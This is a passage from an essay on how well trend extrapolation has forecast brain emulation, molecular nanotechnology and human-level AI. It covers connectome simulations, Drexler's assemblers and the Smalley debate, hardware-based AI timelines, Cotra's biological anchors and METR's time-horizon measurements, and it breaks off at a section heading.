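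Simeon and colleagues trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, without modeling the underlying biology. The networks could predict a worm's neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. The errors fell as the researchers added data, at a rate that suggests predicting about two minutes would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

Schons thinks critics make too much of the lack of a worm emulation. A crawling worm twists into so many shapes, and moves its head so quickly, that software loses track of its neurons. Recording from a larger animal that holds still can be easier. These difficulties are a good reason not to treat the worm as proof that emulation is impossible. But they also support the point about forecasts, because the delay comes from collecting data, and faster computers did not prevent it.

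Simulations of the fruit fly have worked better. In 2024 a group at the University of California, Berkeley, published a model of all the fly's roughly 140,000 brain neurons, using a connectome that other scientists had spent five years making. When the researchers sent simulated sugar signals into the model's taste neurons, activity spread to the neurons involved in feeding, and the firing matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. The model also reproduced activity involved in grooming.

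This is the best evidence so far that a wiring map can predict what a circuit does, even with very simple simulated neurons. But most of the virtual brain was silent during the test, and the model did not fly, court or learn. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues point out that feeding is an instinct, so reproducing it does not show that a scan can recover an individual animal's memories.

Berg and colleagues have since mapped a male fly's entire central nervous system, including the nerve cord that controls its legs and wings. Researchers can now trace connections from the senses through the brain to the nerves that move the body. The map, like others made with electron microscopes, contains little information about how strongly each connection acts. For mice, Schons reports only models of brain regions, such as one with 50,000 neurons from the visual cortex.

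### What the human-scale simulation showed

The 86-billion-neuron simulation by Wenlian Lu's team at Fudan University in Shanghai sounds much closer to a human emulation than the worm or fly models, but the team generated the connections between individual neurons statistically. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) bases the wiring on scans of one of the researchers. The scanner divided his brain into about 24,000 blocks, and the model gave each block an average of 3.6 million neurons. The scans suggested how strongly the blocks were connected but could not show which neuron connected to which.

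While the man was resting, the simulated brain activity matched his functional MRI scans, which track blood oxygen, with a correlation of 0.93. The team had tuned the model to those same scans, so a close match was expected. They tuned it with only 200 million neurons, and larger versions gave very similar signals. Since a model with 0.2% of the neurons can match the scans, the match is little evidence that the other 99.8% behave like real ones.

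In a harder test, the man looked at pictures. The researchers fed the model a signal based on activity in his visual cortex and compared the rest of the simulated brain with his real scans. The average correlation fell to 0.53. They also used the simulated activity to predict how pleasant he would find 30 pictures, and the predictions correlated with his ratings at 0.575. That is better than chance, but it comes from one person and a small number of pictures.

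Lu and colleagues list the model's limitations, including synapses that do not change with learning and signals that arrive without the delays they have in a real brain. The team's main achievement was technical, showing that existing hardware could hold and run so large a network, although one second of brain activity took between 65 and 119 seconds to simulate.

### Why more FLOP/s would not be enough

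That slowness came mostly from communication. Schons explains that the graphics processors spent much of their time waiting for signals from one another.

This matters for forecasts because communication has improved much more slowly than processing. Zanichelli and colleagues give the rates below. The last column shows how long each would take to improve 65-fold, the speedup the Fudan simulation would need to keep up with a real brain at its lowest firing rate.

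| Hardware measure | Growth every two years | Decade time | Time to improve 65-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing speed | 3-fold | 4.2 years | 8 years |
| Speed of moving data to and from memory | 1.6-fold | 9.8 years | 18 years |
| Speed of moving data between chips | 1.4-fold | 13.7 years | 25 years |

A forecaster who used the FLOP/s trend could therefore predict even the hardware 17 years too early. Updating synapses only when a spike arrives could shorten the wait, though it saves less when many neurons are firing.

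Memory is a limit too. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain would take about 10^14 FLOP/s, which one modern AI chip can provide, and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, which would require four to seven of the largest chips. Schons estimates that simulating a human brain with the simplest neuron models would take about 10^19 FLOP/s and 20,000 chips, fewer than the largest AI data centres already have.

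The main conclusion of the 2025 report is that a lack of data now limits emulation more than a lack of computing. To learn how structure produces activity, researchers need recordings and a wiring map from the same animal, and this combination is extremely rare. Evidence from the worm strongly supports the conclusion, but it is less certain for humans because the computing estimates leave out long-term learning and most brain chemistry. If an emulation needs the 10^22 FLOP/s that Sandberg and Bostrom estimated for electrophysiology, hardware could still be the last requirement to be met.

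The field is also very small. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. One of the most ambitious current projects, which recorded about 70,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish and then scanned the same fish's brain, has cost a little over $10 million since 2019. Schons thinks that about $100 million could pay for the data needed to emulate a brain with under a million neurons. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft invested about 2,000 times that amount in one quarter of 2026. Zanichelli and colleagues hope to attract people and money to the field, and one of them, Philip Shiu, owns shares in the brain emulation company Eon Systems. Even so, a field this small could speed up a lot with more funding, and a trend based on its past progress would not account for that.

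### The case for faster progress

Schons used to find human brain emulation absurd and changed his mind because of three recent advances in mapping.

In expansion microscopy, researchers soak brain tissue in a polymer that swells, enlarging the tissue up to 20 times in each direction so that an ordinary light microscope can show finer detail. Such a microscope cannot separate details less than about 200 nanometres apart. After a 20-fold expansion, that distance corresponds to 10 nanometres in the original brain, which is fine enough to follow neurons. Researchers can also stain particular proteins, which gives them some of the chemical information that electron microscopy does not provide.

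E11 Bio, a research non-profit, has developed protein barcodes that distinguish each neuron from its neighbours. Each neuron makes its own combination of proteins, and coloured antibodies label them. Software can use the colours to match pieces of the same neuron, even across a gap in the images.

The third advance is PATHFINDER, a tracing system from Google Research. It was trained on thousands of neurons that people had checked, and it rejects joins that would produce an unrealistic shape. It made proofreading 84 times as fast on high-quality images, at about 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour. At that speed, proofreading a mouse brain would take about 7.4 million hours. At the wage Zanichelli and colleagues use for proofreaders, $10 an hour, that would cost about $74 million. Two years earlier, the Wellcome report had estimated $7 billion to $21 billion.

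AI has gone a long way towards solving the problem that Merkle could not put a date on, at least for a mouse. At this rate, proofreading a map of a human brain would still take 20 billion hours and cost about $200 billion. Tracing would have to become at least another hundred times as efficient to make a human map affordable, which is plausible given how fast it has improved.

Cheaper maps do not solve the recording problem, so optimists hope to use neurons' structure to work out how they behave. Some evidence suggests this can work, as Holler and colleagues found in 2021 that the size of a synapse in mouse cortex reliably predicts its strength. The plan is to learn many such relationships in worms, fish and flies, where researchers can measure almost everything, and then apply them to mammals. Schons calls this approach speculative and surprisingly underexplored.

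AI might also take over much of the research. Schons expects it to speed up some steps enormously but doubts that the whole process will speed up as much, because people still have to raise animals, prepare tissue and run microscopes. Suppose a project would take 30 years, including ten years of physical work that AI cannot shorten. If AI made everything else ten times as fast, the project would take 12 years, and even infinitely fast AI could not get it below ten. There is less reason for doubt if AI also designs better microscopes and experiments, since that would shorten the physical work too.

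Schons expects an accurate emulation of a brain with under a million neurons in three to eight years. If that succeeds, his optimistic forecast is a mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He adds that the mouse emulation could take ten years longer and the human one 20 to 50. The human budget depends on scanning becoming much cheaper, since he estimates that the first human connectome alone would cost about $100 billion at today's equipment prices.

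Neuroscientists are generally more cautious. In the survey by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, the median respondent gave even odds of an emulated worm by 2045, a mouse by 2065 and a human by 2125, with a 10% chance of a human by 2075. They answered in 2024, before PATHFINDER came out, so some might give earlier dates now. The disagreement may also be partly about what counts as an emulation. The survey covered emulations that behave just like the brain they copy, while Schons expects the first human emulation to be a generic brain that combines data from many people and has no one person's memories. He considers uploading a particular person a further, more speculative step.

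## Nanotechnology: why smaller parts did not lead to molecular assemblers

Forecasters of molecular nanotechnology plotted the size of the smallest things that industry could make, then extended the curve to find the year when those things would be the size of a molecule. Some laboratories reached that size roughly on time, but nobody has built a molecular assembler.

The engineer K. Eric Drexler popularised assemblers in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. Edge's *Molecular Manufacturing* describes his scheme, in which vast numbers of assemblers would build objects of almost any size. The Japanese researcher Norio Taniguchi had coined the word "nanotechnology" in 1974 for precision machining, according to MIT Technology Review. Many people now use it for any technology with parts smaller than about 100 nanometres, and some forecasts switched from one meaning to another.

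### The curves and the dates

Taniguchi charted how accurately machinists could make a part. The error had fallen roughly exponentially, and extending the trend brought it close to one nanometre, the width of about four silicon atoms, around 2010. Robert Keyes, a physicist at IBM, drew similar charts of the number of atoms and the amount of energy that computers used for each bit. Merkle, who had planned the mapping of the human brain, used these charts to argue for nanotechnology. Their trends, if extended, reached the molecular scale between about 2010 and 2020.

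Merkle wrote in *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* (MIT Technology Review, 1997) that keeping computer hardware "on schedule" would require "the development of molecular manufacturing by about 2010 or 2020". He expected lithography, which prints circuits on silicon with light, to reach its limits in about a decade. After that, each switch might contain fewer than 1,000 atoms, all of which would have to be in exactly the right place.

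This argument shows what the trend would need to continue, but it gives no reason to think that engineers will achieve it, because the trend could slow down instead. Merkle recognized this, calling extrapolation "philosophically debatable" and writing that no law prevented the schedule from slipping.

In *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), Kurzweil told a US House committee that electronic and mechanical devices were shrinking by a factor of 5.6 in each dimension every decade. If that continued, he said, "most of technology will be 'nanotechnology' by the 2020s". He concluded that in a couple of decades a golden age would come when people could make almost any product for pennies per pound.

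At a 5.6-fold reduction per decade, a part three micrometres wide in 2003 would pass below 100 nanometres in about 2023. It would then count as nanotechnology in the loose sense that Kurzweil had described earlier in the same testimony, when he added that electronics already qualified. But a silicon cube 100 nanometres wide contains about 50 million atoms, and a manufacturer can make one without controlling where any of them goes. Making products for pennies per pound depends on assemblers, and the rate of shrinking can't be used to predict when those could be built.

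Drexler did not get his dates by extrapolating a curve. According to Reason's *It's a Small, Small World*, he hated making such predictions, but people always asked, so he worked out an answer. He gave it to a Senate subcommittee in June 1992. James Lewis of the Foresight Institute, an organisation founded to promote Drexler's vision, records two later estimates by Drexler and one by Kurzweil.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Year it implies | Basis |
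|---|---|---|---|
| Patrick Arnett of IBM, quoted in 1991 | Chip features "at the atomic scale at 2020 or so" | 2020 | Chip trend |
| Drexler, 1992 | "15 years would not be surprising for major, large-scale applications" | 2007 | Judgement |
| Drexler, 1994 | Plan on 20 years if counting on the benefits | 2014 | Judgement |
| Drexler, 1994 | Plan on 10 years if worried that a competitor will get there first | 2004 | Judgement |
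| Merkle, 1997 | "by about 2010 or 2020" | 2010 to 2020 | Trends in computer hardware |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Most likely debut of advanced nanotechnology | 2025 | His models of technology trends |

Arnett forecast only the size of chip features. Drexler's two figures from 1994 are planning assumptions, and it is reasonable to prepare for a danger sooner than you count on a benefit. Even so, every year in the table has passed. Lewis wrote in about 2018 that there was "no sign that anyone is close to perfecting such a device", and wondered whether it would always appear to be about 20 years away.

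### What happened to the curves

Chip features have shrunk a great deal, though by less than Kurzweil's rate of 5.6-fold per decade. Theis (2007), in a presentation for IBM Research, gave the gate length of manufactured transistors as 35 nanometres. At Kurzweil's rate, that length would have fallen to 2.6 nanometres by 2022, but gates on the most advanced chips were still more than ten nanometres long.

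The names of chip generations obscure how much the shrinking has slowed. The industry called its 2022 generation "3 nanometre", but on its own roadmap neighbouring gates were 48 nanometres apart. Some parts of a transistor, such as its thinnest insulating layers, do measure only a few nanometres. The number in the name once described a real length on the chip, but it is now a label for the next product. A forecaster who plots these names will see a steady trend long after the parts have almost stopped shrinking.

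Energy use is also far from the molecular scale, since today's logic gates use at least 35,000 times Landauer's minimum. The number of atoms per bit did reach that scale, at least in the laboratory. In 2017, within the 2010 to 2020 period, IBM researchers stored one bit in a single holmium atom. The work required a microscope at very low temperature and brought them no closer to a machine that could build a car.

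Nanometre-scale products were on sale before most of these forecasts. *Unbounding the Future*, a 1991 book by Drexler, Chris Peterson and Gayle Pergamit, quotes the IBM physicist John Foster on the lubricant in hard disks, a layer one molecule thick (about a nanometre) that IBM shipped every day. Manufacturers could make a layer that thin because the molecules spread over the surface by themselves.

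### Why shrinking is a different skill from assembling

Lithography handles atoms in bulk. A chip maker shines a pattern onto a coated wafer, then etches away or deposits material where the pattern allows. Better lenses and shorter wavelengths make the pattern finer, but no step in the process manipulates molecules individually.

Drexler and his co-authors recognised this in 1991. They wrote that microtechnology, meaning chip-making methods and the tiny gears and motors made with them, apparently "cannot be refined into nanotechnology". They thought makers of small machines were trying to build smaller, while molecular engineers already had small molecules and needed to build bigger. Other enthusiasts missed the distinction. Commenting on *The Singularity Is Far*, Michael Vassar called nanotechnology the "culmination of precision machining", a field he traced to the medieval caliphates.

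Merkle's article gives a good idea of what an assembler would have to do instead. To add carbon to a diamond surface, it would:

1. hold a tool with a strong attraction to hydrogen over one chosen spot and pull off a hydrogen atom, then do the same next to it
2. bring up a second tool carrying a pair of carbon atoms, which would bond to the two bare spots and come off the tool
3. cap any reactive spots that it wanted to leave alone with hydrogen from a third tool

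It would have to repeat steps like these hundreds of millions of times, almost without error. If each step goes wrong with probability e, the chance of finishing N steps without a mistake is:

(1 − e)^N

Merkle gave error rates for several existing processes. The last column applies the formula to 300 million steps.

| Process | Errors per step | Chance of 300 million steps without a mistake |
|---|---|---|
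| A very good chemical synthesis | 1 in 100 | effectively zero |
| A ribosome (the cell's protein-making machine) adding an amino acid | 1 in 10,000 | effectively zero |
| A cell copying its DNA, with error correction | 1 in 1 billion | 74% |

The last row supports Merkle's argument because it shows that molecular machinery can be accurate enough. But cells achieve this accuracy by checking and repairing one kind of molecule, and an assembler would need a way to check each new piece of a diamond structure.

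Speed is as large a problem. An assembler that copied itself in a day using 300 million operations would have about 0.3 milliseconds for each. Merkle wrote that scanning probe microscopes, which can push atoms with a sharp tip, took hours to arrange a few atoms. If that means an hour per atom, the microscopes were about 12 million times too slow.

Drexler expected assemblers to overcome slowness by copying themselves. *Engines of Creation*, in a passage reproduced in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, imagines a replicator of a billion atoms that places a million atoms per second. It copies itself in 1,000 seconds, so after ten hours there would be:

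2^36 = 69 billion replicators

The number of replicators would grow exponentially, doubling every 17 minutes, but only after somebody had built the first one. A probe that placed one atom per second would take 32 years to build it. The charts tracked the size of parts and did not measure progress towards that first machine, such as improvements in placing, bonding or checking molecules.

### The dispute between Smalley and Drexler

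Richard Smalley, the best-known critic of assemblers, began as an admirer. A chemist at Rice University who later shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the carbon molecule C60, he gave Drexler's books to the university's governors. Even then he saw a practical difficulty. He told *Reason* that a probe was like a single finger or even an elbow, and that researchers had no way to pick something up between two of them.

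By 2001 the chemist Richard Smalley thought the difficulty was fundamental. He argued in *Scientific American* that an assembler would need many fingers, because a chemical reaction involves the atoms around the one being moved, and all of them have to be controlled. The fingers would themselves be made of atoms, so they would not fit into the space. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. He also described a "sticky fingers" problem, in which atoms would bond to the manipulator and could not be released.

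Drexler and several colleagues replied that their designs did not use the fingers Smalley described. A tool would carry one reactive group on its tip, and the surrounding atoms would stay in place because they were already bonded to the workpiece. The tool would release the group because it bonded more strongly to the workpiece than to the tip. They also pointed to ribosomes, which build proteins reliably without such fingers.

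In 2003 Drexler and Smalley continued their debate in letters printed in *Chemical & Engineering News*. Smalley argued that ribosomes and enzymes work in water, which limits what they can make. Drexler wrote that his proposed machines would work without a solvent and guide reactions by position. Smalley thought that pushing two molecules together would rarely produce the desired reaction.

Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers. Hyojune Lee and Wilson Ho had already used a scanning probe in 1999 to carry a carbon monoxide molecule to an iron atom and bond the two. That reaction refutes the claim that nobody can do chemistry by positioning molecules. It does not settle Smalley's broader doubt, because an assembler needs many reliable reactions, and researchers have to find and test each one.

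### Jones on heat and sticky surfaces

The physicist Richard Jones, one of the contributors whom IEEE Spectrum's *Waiting for the Rapture* introduces as critics of singularity forecasts, argued that Drexler's machines would work badly, not that they would break a law of physics. He said they copy the rigid gears and bearings of ordinary engineering, which are poorly suited to the scale of molecules, where heat keeps everything shaking and surfaces attract one another strongly. The machines in living cells are soft and use both effects. Random motion brings their parts together, and sticky surfaces hold the right ones in place.

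Merkle and Drexler's answer was to make the arm stiff and keep it in a vacuum. The typical distance that heat moves the tip is:

displacement = √(k × T / stiffness)

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature, an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre shakes by about 0.02 nanometres. Neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond are about 0.15 nanometres apart, so the tip would stay over the right atom. Merkle (1994) cites a design for an arm 100 nanometres long with a worst-case accuracy of 0.1 to 0.2 nanometres, which is roughly what his step for removing hydrogen requires.

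So a stiff enough arm could work despite the shaking. But an arm a hundred times softer would shake by 0.2 nanometres, more than the distance between two bonded carbon atoms. The first assembler cannot be built by another assembler, and Drexler and his co-authors thought that early machines might use proteins, which they described as "soft, squishy molecules that are only marginally suitable". Shaking would therefore be a bigger problem for the machines needed to build the first diamond assembler than for the assembler itself.

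Operating in a vacuum is also difficult because the machine has to take in raw material without letting in stray molecules. Jones doubted that designers had solved this. He also questioned whether very small pieces of diamond would keep the shapes in the drawings, since atoms at a surface can rearrange themselves. Researchers can study these problems with computer models, but they would need a working device to settle them.

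### Feasible does not mean soon

Drexler has always based his case on physical analysis. In the 1991 book, he and his co-authors wrote that the behaviour of molecular machines could be calculated but that timetables "can only be guessed at". This is a fair defence against critics who treat his whole argument as an extrapolation. The curves were a poor guide, but that does not show that assemblers are impossible.

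The defence also means that the analysis cannot support a date, because proving that a machine can exist does not show how long it will take to develop. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, Robin Hanson praises Drexler's physical conclusions but writes that they are consistent with technology growing at current rates for another few centuries before it reaches the limits Drexler described. They would be equally consistent with much slower growth lasting for millennia.

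Drexler blames part of the delay on misdirected money. The United States started its National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2001 and spent billions on it. In a later edition of *Engines of Creation*, Drexler recalls that the initiative looked from a distance like support for his vision, but a closer look "showed a different reality". In an open letter, *Dear Mr. President*, he complained that short-term work had diverted resources from molecular machine systems.

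More money would probably have brought more progress, though nobody can tell how much. The complaint about funding also undermines one of Drexler's own reasons for optimism. *Reason* reports his argument that the technology could hardly be avoided, because several routes led to it and every step would bring rewards. The steps did bring rewards, and researchers pursued them. Protein design, one of his routes, earned David Baker a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for making new proteins with uses of their own. Chip makers earned money each time they shrank a transistor, without needing any plan to build an assembler.

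### What people can build atom by atom

In 1989 IBM researchers spelled "IBM" with 35 xenon atoms on a nickel surface cooled to 4 degrees above absolute zero. In 2016 a team in Delft stored about 8,000 bits by moving gaps in a layer of chlorine atoms. That is a 230-fold increase in 27 years, or tenfold every 11.4 years. Extrapolating at that rate with the date formula would put 300 million placements in 2068.

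The date would be almost worthless because it rests on two points, and both teams slid atoms or gaps around on a flat, cold surface. An assembler has to form strong bonds in three dimensions, so the curve could reach 300 million without anyone having built one.

Work on silicon is closer to what Merkle had in mind. Researchers use a probe to remove chosen hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface, then let in a gas that leaves phosphorus in the gaps. In 2025 a team at Silicon Quantum Computing in Sydney reported a working quantum processor with 11 qubits, built around nine phosphorus atoms in two clusters. The device is useful because it needs only a few atoms in the right place, and conventional methods produced the surrounding silicon.

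DNA origami builds much larger numbers of objects at once. Researchers mix a long strand of DNA with about 200 short ones, designed to stick to particular places on the long strand and fold it into a shape about 100 nanometres across. Billions of copies form in a test tube, but errors are common. In 2018, Maximilian Strauss and colleagues found that a given short strand was present in between 48% and 95% of copies, depending on its position in the shape. DNA is also far softer than diamond, and the method places whole strands, each with hundreds of atoms, rather than single atoms.

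Some research still aims directly at atomically precise manufacturing. The US Department of Energy funded work at Zyvex Labs in Texas, and the resulting paper, *Digital atomic scale fabrication an inverse Moore's Law*, accepts that the old trend in precision is approaching a limit set by the size of atoms. It proposes building up from individual atoms instead. Atoms on a crystal sit at fixed positions, so a machine could treat each one as present or absent and correct mistakes, much as a computer corrects a wrong bit. The paper predicts that this will start a new exponential trend, beginning slowly in a few niche markets, but a prediction is weaker evidence than an observed trend.

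### What a useful trend line would measure

In 2006, a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed or energy efficiency of molecular manufacturing systems. These are the quantities a forecaster should want records of.

The most informative single measure of progress would be the number of atoms in the largest three-dimensional object that a machine has built to plan, with every atom strongly bonded in its intended place. Drexler's replicator would require about a billion. Each reported result should include the error rate before and after correction, because a team can get one perfect object by making thousands and discarding the rest. It should also include the building time and the number of tools working at once, because a thousand probes working in parallel would raise output a thousandfold without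 making any of them more accurate.

A chart of progress toward molecular assemblers would have to track machines that can make many different shapes. A chemist can grow a large, nearly perfect crystal only because its atoms repeat the same pattern. Such a crystal would rank first on a chart of size and precision, but growing it would not bring an assembler closer.

Even a good record of this kind would leave out the first time a machine builds a working copy of its own tools. Until then, progress depends on people making better equipment, but afterwards it could be much faster. A forecaster could use the trend to estimate when machines will be able to build something as complex as an assembler, but would need a separate estimate of how long designing a working one will take.

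## Superintelligence: where trend forecasts failed and where they were too cautious

Forecasts of AI have been more accurate than forecasts of assemblers or uploading, but some were too early and others too late. Human-level AI did not arrive soon after computers matched the brain's speed, as some people had expected. Since 2024, most forecasters have expected advances later than they came, including some who extended a measured trend.

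### Hardware dates and AI dates

The early forecasts usually give one date for a computer as powerful as a brain and a later, vaguer one for a machine that thinks as well as a person. Readers often treat the two as a single date.

Moravec's first dates were his boldest. In 1978 he wrote in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* that computers were a million times too weak, that the gap "could be closed in ten years", and that human equivalence might come "perhaps by the next decade". According to *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he had assumed an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme, but by the end of the 1970s it was clear there would not be one. AI researchers kept using machines that did about a million instructions per second until about 1990, even though that much computing power kept getting cheaper.

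Moravec was more careful in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that if costs kept falling, a $10 million supercomputer would by 2010 reach the 10^13 operations per second he then thought necessary, and that the same power would be available "in a $1,000 personal computer by 2030". The AI researcher Paul Christiano quotes this passage in the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, because he thinks Yudkowsky mistook a forecast of when the hardware would exist for a forecast of when AI would. Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, checked the book and found that Moravec expected machines to surpass people in every important way within 50 years, or by 2038.

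Ten years later, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) raised the requirement to 10^14 and predicted that "the required hardware will be available in cheap machines in the 2020s". He added that the measured pace would make humanlike robots "possible before the middle of the next century".

In 1993, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argued from the steady improvement of computers that people would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He knew that AI enthusiasts had been predicting it within thirty years for three decades, and he gave specific dates: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." He did not date the hardware separately.

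In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain's computing power by about 2020 and machines to reach human-level intelligence by 2029. In 2005 he kept the 2029 date and added 2045 for the singularity.

| Forecast | Hardware as powerful as a brain | Human-level or superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1978 | 1988 | "perhaps by the next decade" |
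| Moravec, 1988 | before 2010 for $10 million, 2030 for $1,000 | by 2038 |
| Vinge, 1993 | none given | 2005 to 2030 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 2020s for $1,000 | before 2050 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | about 2020 for $1,000 | 2029 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 2020s for $1,000 | 2029, singularity in 2045 |

Moravec's supercomputer arrived early. In 2004 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10^13 operations per second.

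The $1,000 forecasts take a little more arithmetic. At the 2023 price of Nvidia's H100 chip, $1,000 bought about 3.3 × 10^13 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. With the recent decade time of 5.8 years for performance per dollar, the wait from 2023 for Moravec's 10^14 is:

5.8 × log10(10^14 / (3.3 × 10^13)) = 2.8 years

That gives about 2026, inside Moravec's range. The same calculation for Kurzweil's 2 × 10^16 gives 16 years, or 2039, but he had expected about 2020 and later 2023. Correcting for inflation would bring both calculated dates forward by a year or two. The comparison is also generous, since it counts only the chip and uses low-precision arithmetic, but it shows that Moravec scores better mostly because his requirement is 200 times smaller.

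Human-level AI did not arrive with the hardware, even when the hardware forecast was correct. In 2008, the Roadrunner supercomputer had ten times the computing power that Moravec estimated in 1998 such an AI would need, but no program could hold a sensible conversation. Vinge's forecast window runs until 2030, and Kurzweil's date of 2029 looks far more reasonable now than it did ten years ago. But it would be odd to credit Kurzweil's hardware curve for this, because it was off by about sixteen years.

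Dates aside, Moravec anticipated roughly how AI companies work today. He expected companies to train programs on machines perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the ones that would run them, then copy the finished program to every customer.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, asked a better question than when a computer would match a brain. She wanted to know when somebody could afford to train a transformative AI, meaning one that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The forecast has four steps:

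1. Estimate the computing needed to train such an AI with the methods of 2020.
2. Lower that figure each year as algorithms improve.
3. Project how much computing the largest project could buy, from prices and spending.
4. Add up, for each year, the probability that the project can buy enough.

The first step uses several reference points from biology, the "anchors". The lowest is a human lifetime. If a brain does 10^15 FLOP/s and a person takes about 30 years, or 10^9 seconds, to become a capable adult, the total is 10^24 FLOP. The highest is evolution. Cotra added up the computation done by every nervous system since animals first had them and got about 10^41 FLOP. She gave most weight to anchors between these, which are estimates of the computation needed to train a neural network about as large as the brain. According to Kokotajlo, she gave even odds that 10^35 FLOP would be enough with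 2020 algorithms.

Her median date for transformative AI was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040. The lowest anchor, the lifetime figure, has already failed as a prediction. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, 20 times that figure, and it did not transform the economy. This failure does not refute the report, which gave the anchor little weight, but it shows that a single biological figure is weak evidence of how much compute transformative AI needs.

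### Does the brain's computing tell you anything?

Yudkowsky thought the whole approach was unsound. He pointed out that the brain also runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would forecast AI by asking when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. A machine may use a resource so differently from a brain that the brain's consumption is no guide to the machine's. A forecaster could convert one into the other only by knowing how the AI will work, and would then hardly need the anchor.

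Carl Shulman, another AI forecasting researcher, replies that if forecasters have to extrapolate an input to AI progress, they should pay the most attention to computing power because it has changed the most. Over the history of AI, computing power has grown by many powers of ten and the number of researchers by only a few. More computing power also improves algorithms, because it lets researchers run more experiments. This argument does not depend on comparisons with brains.

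In chess, the effects of better hardware and better algorithms can be measured separately, because people can run old programs on new machines and new programs on old ones. Christiano described experiments comparing Fritz, which won the 1995 world computer championship, with a modern program. Modern algorithms would have cut the computing cost of winning in 1995 by a factor of about 50, and modern hardware would have cut it by a factor of far more than 1,000.

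By that test hardware mattered more, but Christiano pointed out that software matters more if the target is 2015-level performance, because old programs gain so little from extra computing at that level that no affordable amount would get them there. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, made the same point with a more extreme example, saying that no amount of hardware turns Eliza, a 1960s chatbot, into GPT-3.

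I would not call either side the winner, a cautious judge might say, and the record since 2021 supports that.

Researchers built modern AI by training neural networks with enormous amounts of computing power, as one would expect from Shulman's argument. But as Yudkowsky had warned, estimates of the brain's computing power did not predict when this would happen.

### Better algorithms multiply the computing

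Halving the computing an algorithm needs for the same result has the same effect as doubling the computer's speed. Forecasters therefore multiply the growth in computing by the growth in algorithmic efficiency and call the product effective compute.

Cotra assumed that the computing needed for a given result would halve every two to three years, which is a gain of 26% to 41% a year. Anson Ho and co-authors, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), put the gain at about sixfold a year. To see what this does to a date, suppose a technology needs ten billion times as much effective computing as today's largest training run, and that training computing keeps growing 4.4-fold a year:

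| Gain from algorithms | Growth in effective computing | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4-fold a year | 15.5 years |
| 1.3-fold a year | 5.7-fold a year | 13 years |
| 6-fold a year | 26-fold a year | 7 years |

A forecaster who got the hardware trend exactly right could still be six years late by using the smaller gain from algorithms.

The two factors are not independent, however. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In his made-up example, a technique saves 10% of the compute at 10^20 FLOP and makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. If compute stopped growing, some of the measured progress in algorithms would disappear, so the sixfold rate is unreliable for forecasts in which power or money runs short.

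Forecasts based only on computing power can therefore be too optimistic or too cautious. In 2008, a forecaster could have concluded from computing power that machines were ready, when nobody knew how to program them. Today, if the sixfold rate is right, a forecaster who counts only computing power leaves out more than half of the growth in effective computing, measured on a logarithmic scale.

### METR's time horizon

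Since about 2025, forecasters have increasingly extrapolated from measurements of what AI can do. The best known of these measurements is METR's time horizon. METR records how long skilled people take to complete various tasks, mostly in software. It then gives the same tasks to an AI and fits a curve to the AI's success rate against the logarithm of the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which that curve crosses 50%, though the AI may finish a task of that length in minutes.

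The doubling time has shortened. The first three rates below come from Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), and the last comes from *METR Time Horizons* after METR revised its tasks in 2026.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run trend | 210 days | 3.3-fold |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
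| 2026 estimate | about 110 days | 10-fold |

Forecasts from this trend have been both too high and too low. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that AI might reach eight hours by August 2025, but it did not. In January 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, was at about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that her forecast was already much too conservative, with ten months of the year left.

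The measurement had become very imprecise by then. The 95% range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the time horizon doubles every four months, that range covers nearly 15 months of progress, and its bottom end would mean almost no improvement on Opus 4.5. METR had too few long tasks, and for many of those it had guessed how long they would take a human.

Equal steps on the scale may not be equally hard either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. AI improving at a constant rate would have passed through the easier range quickly, which a forecaster could have mistaken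 for acceleration. This doesn't explain the growth from 5 hours to 12, which lies outside that range.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

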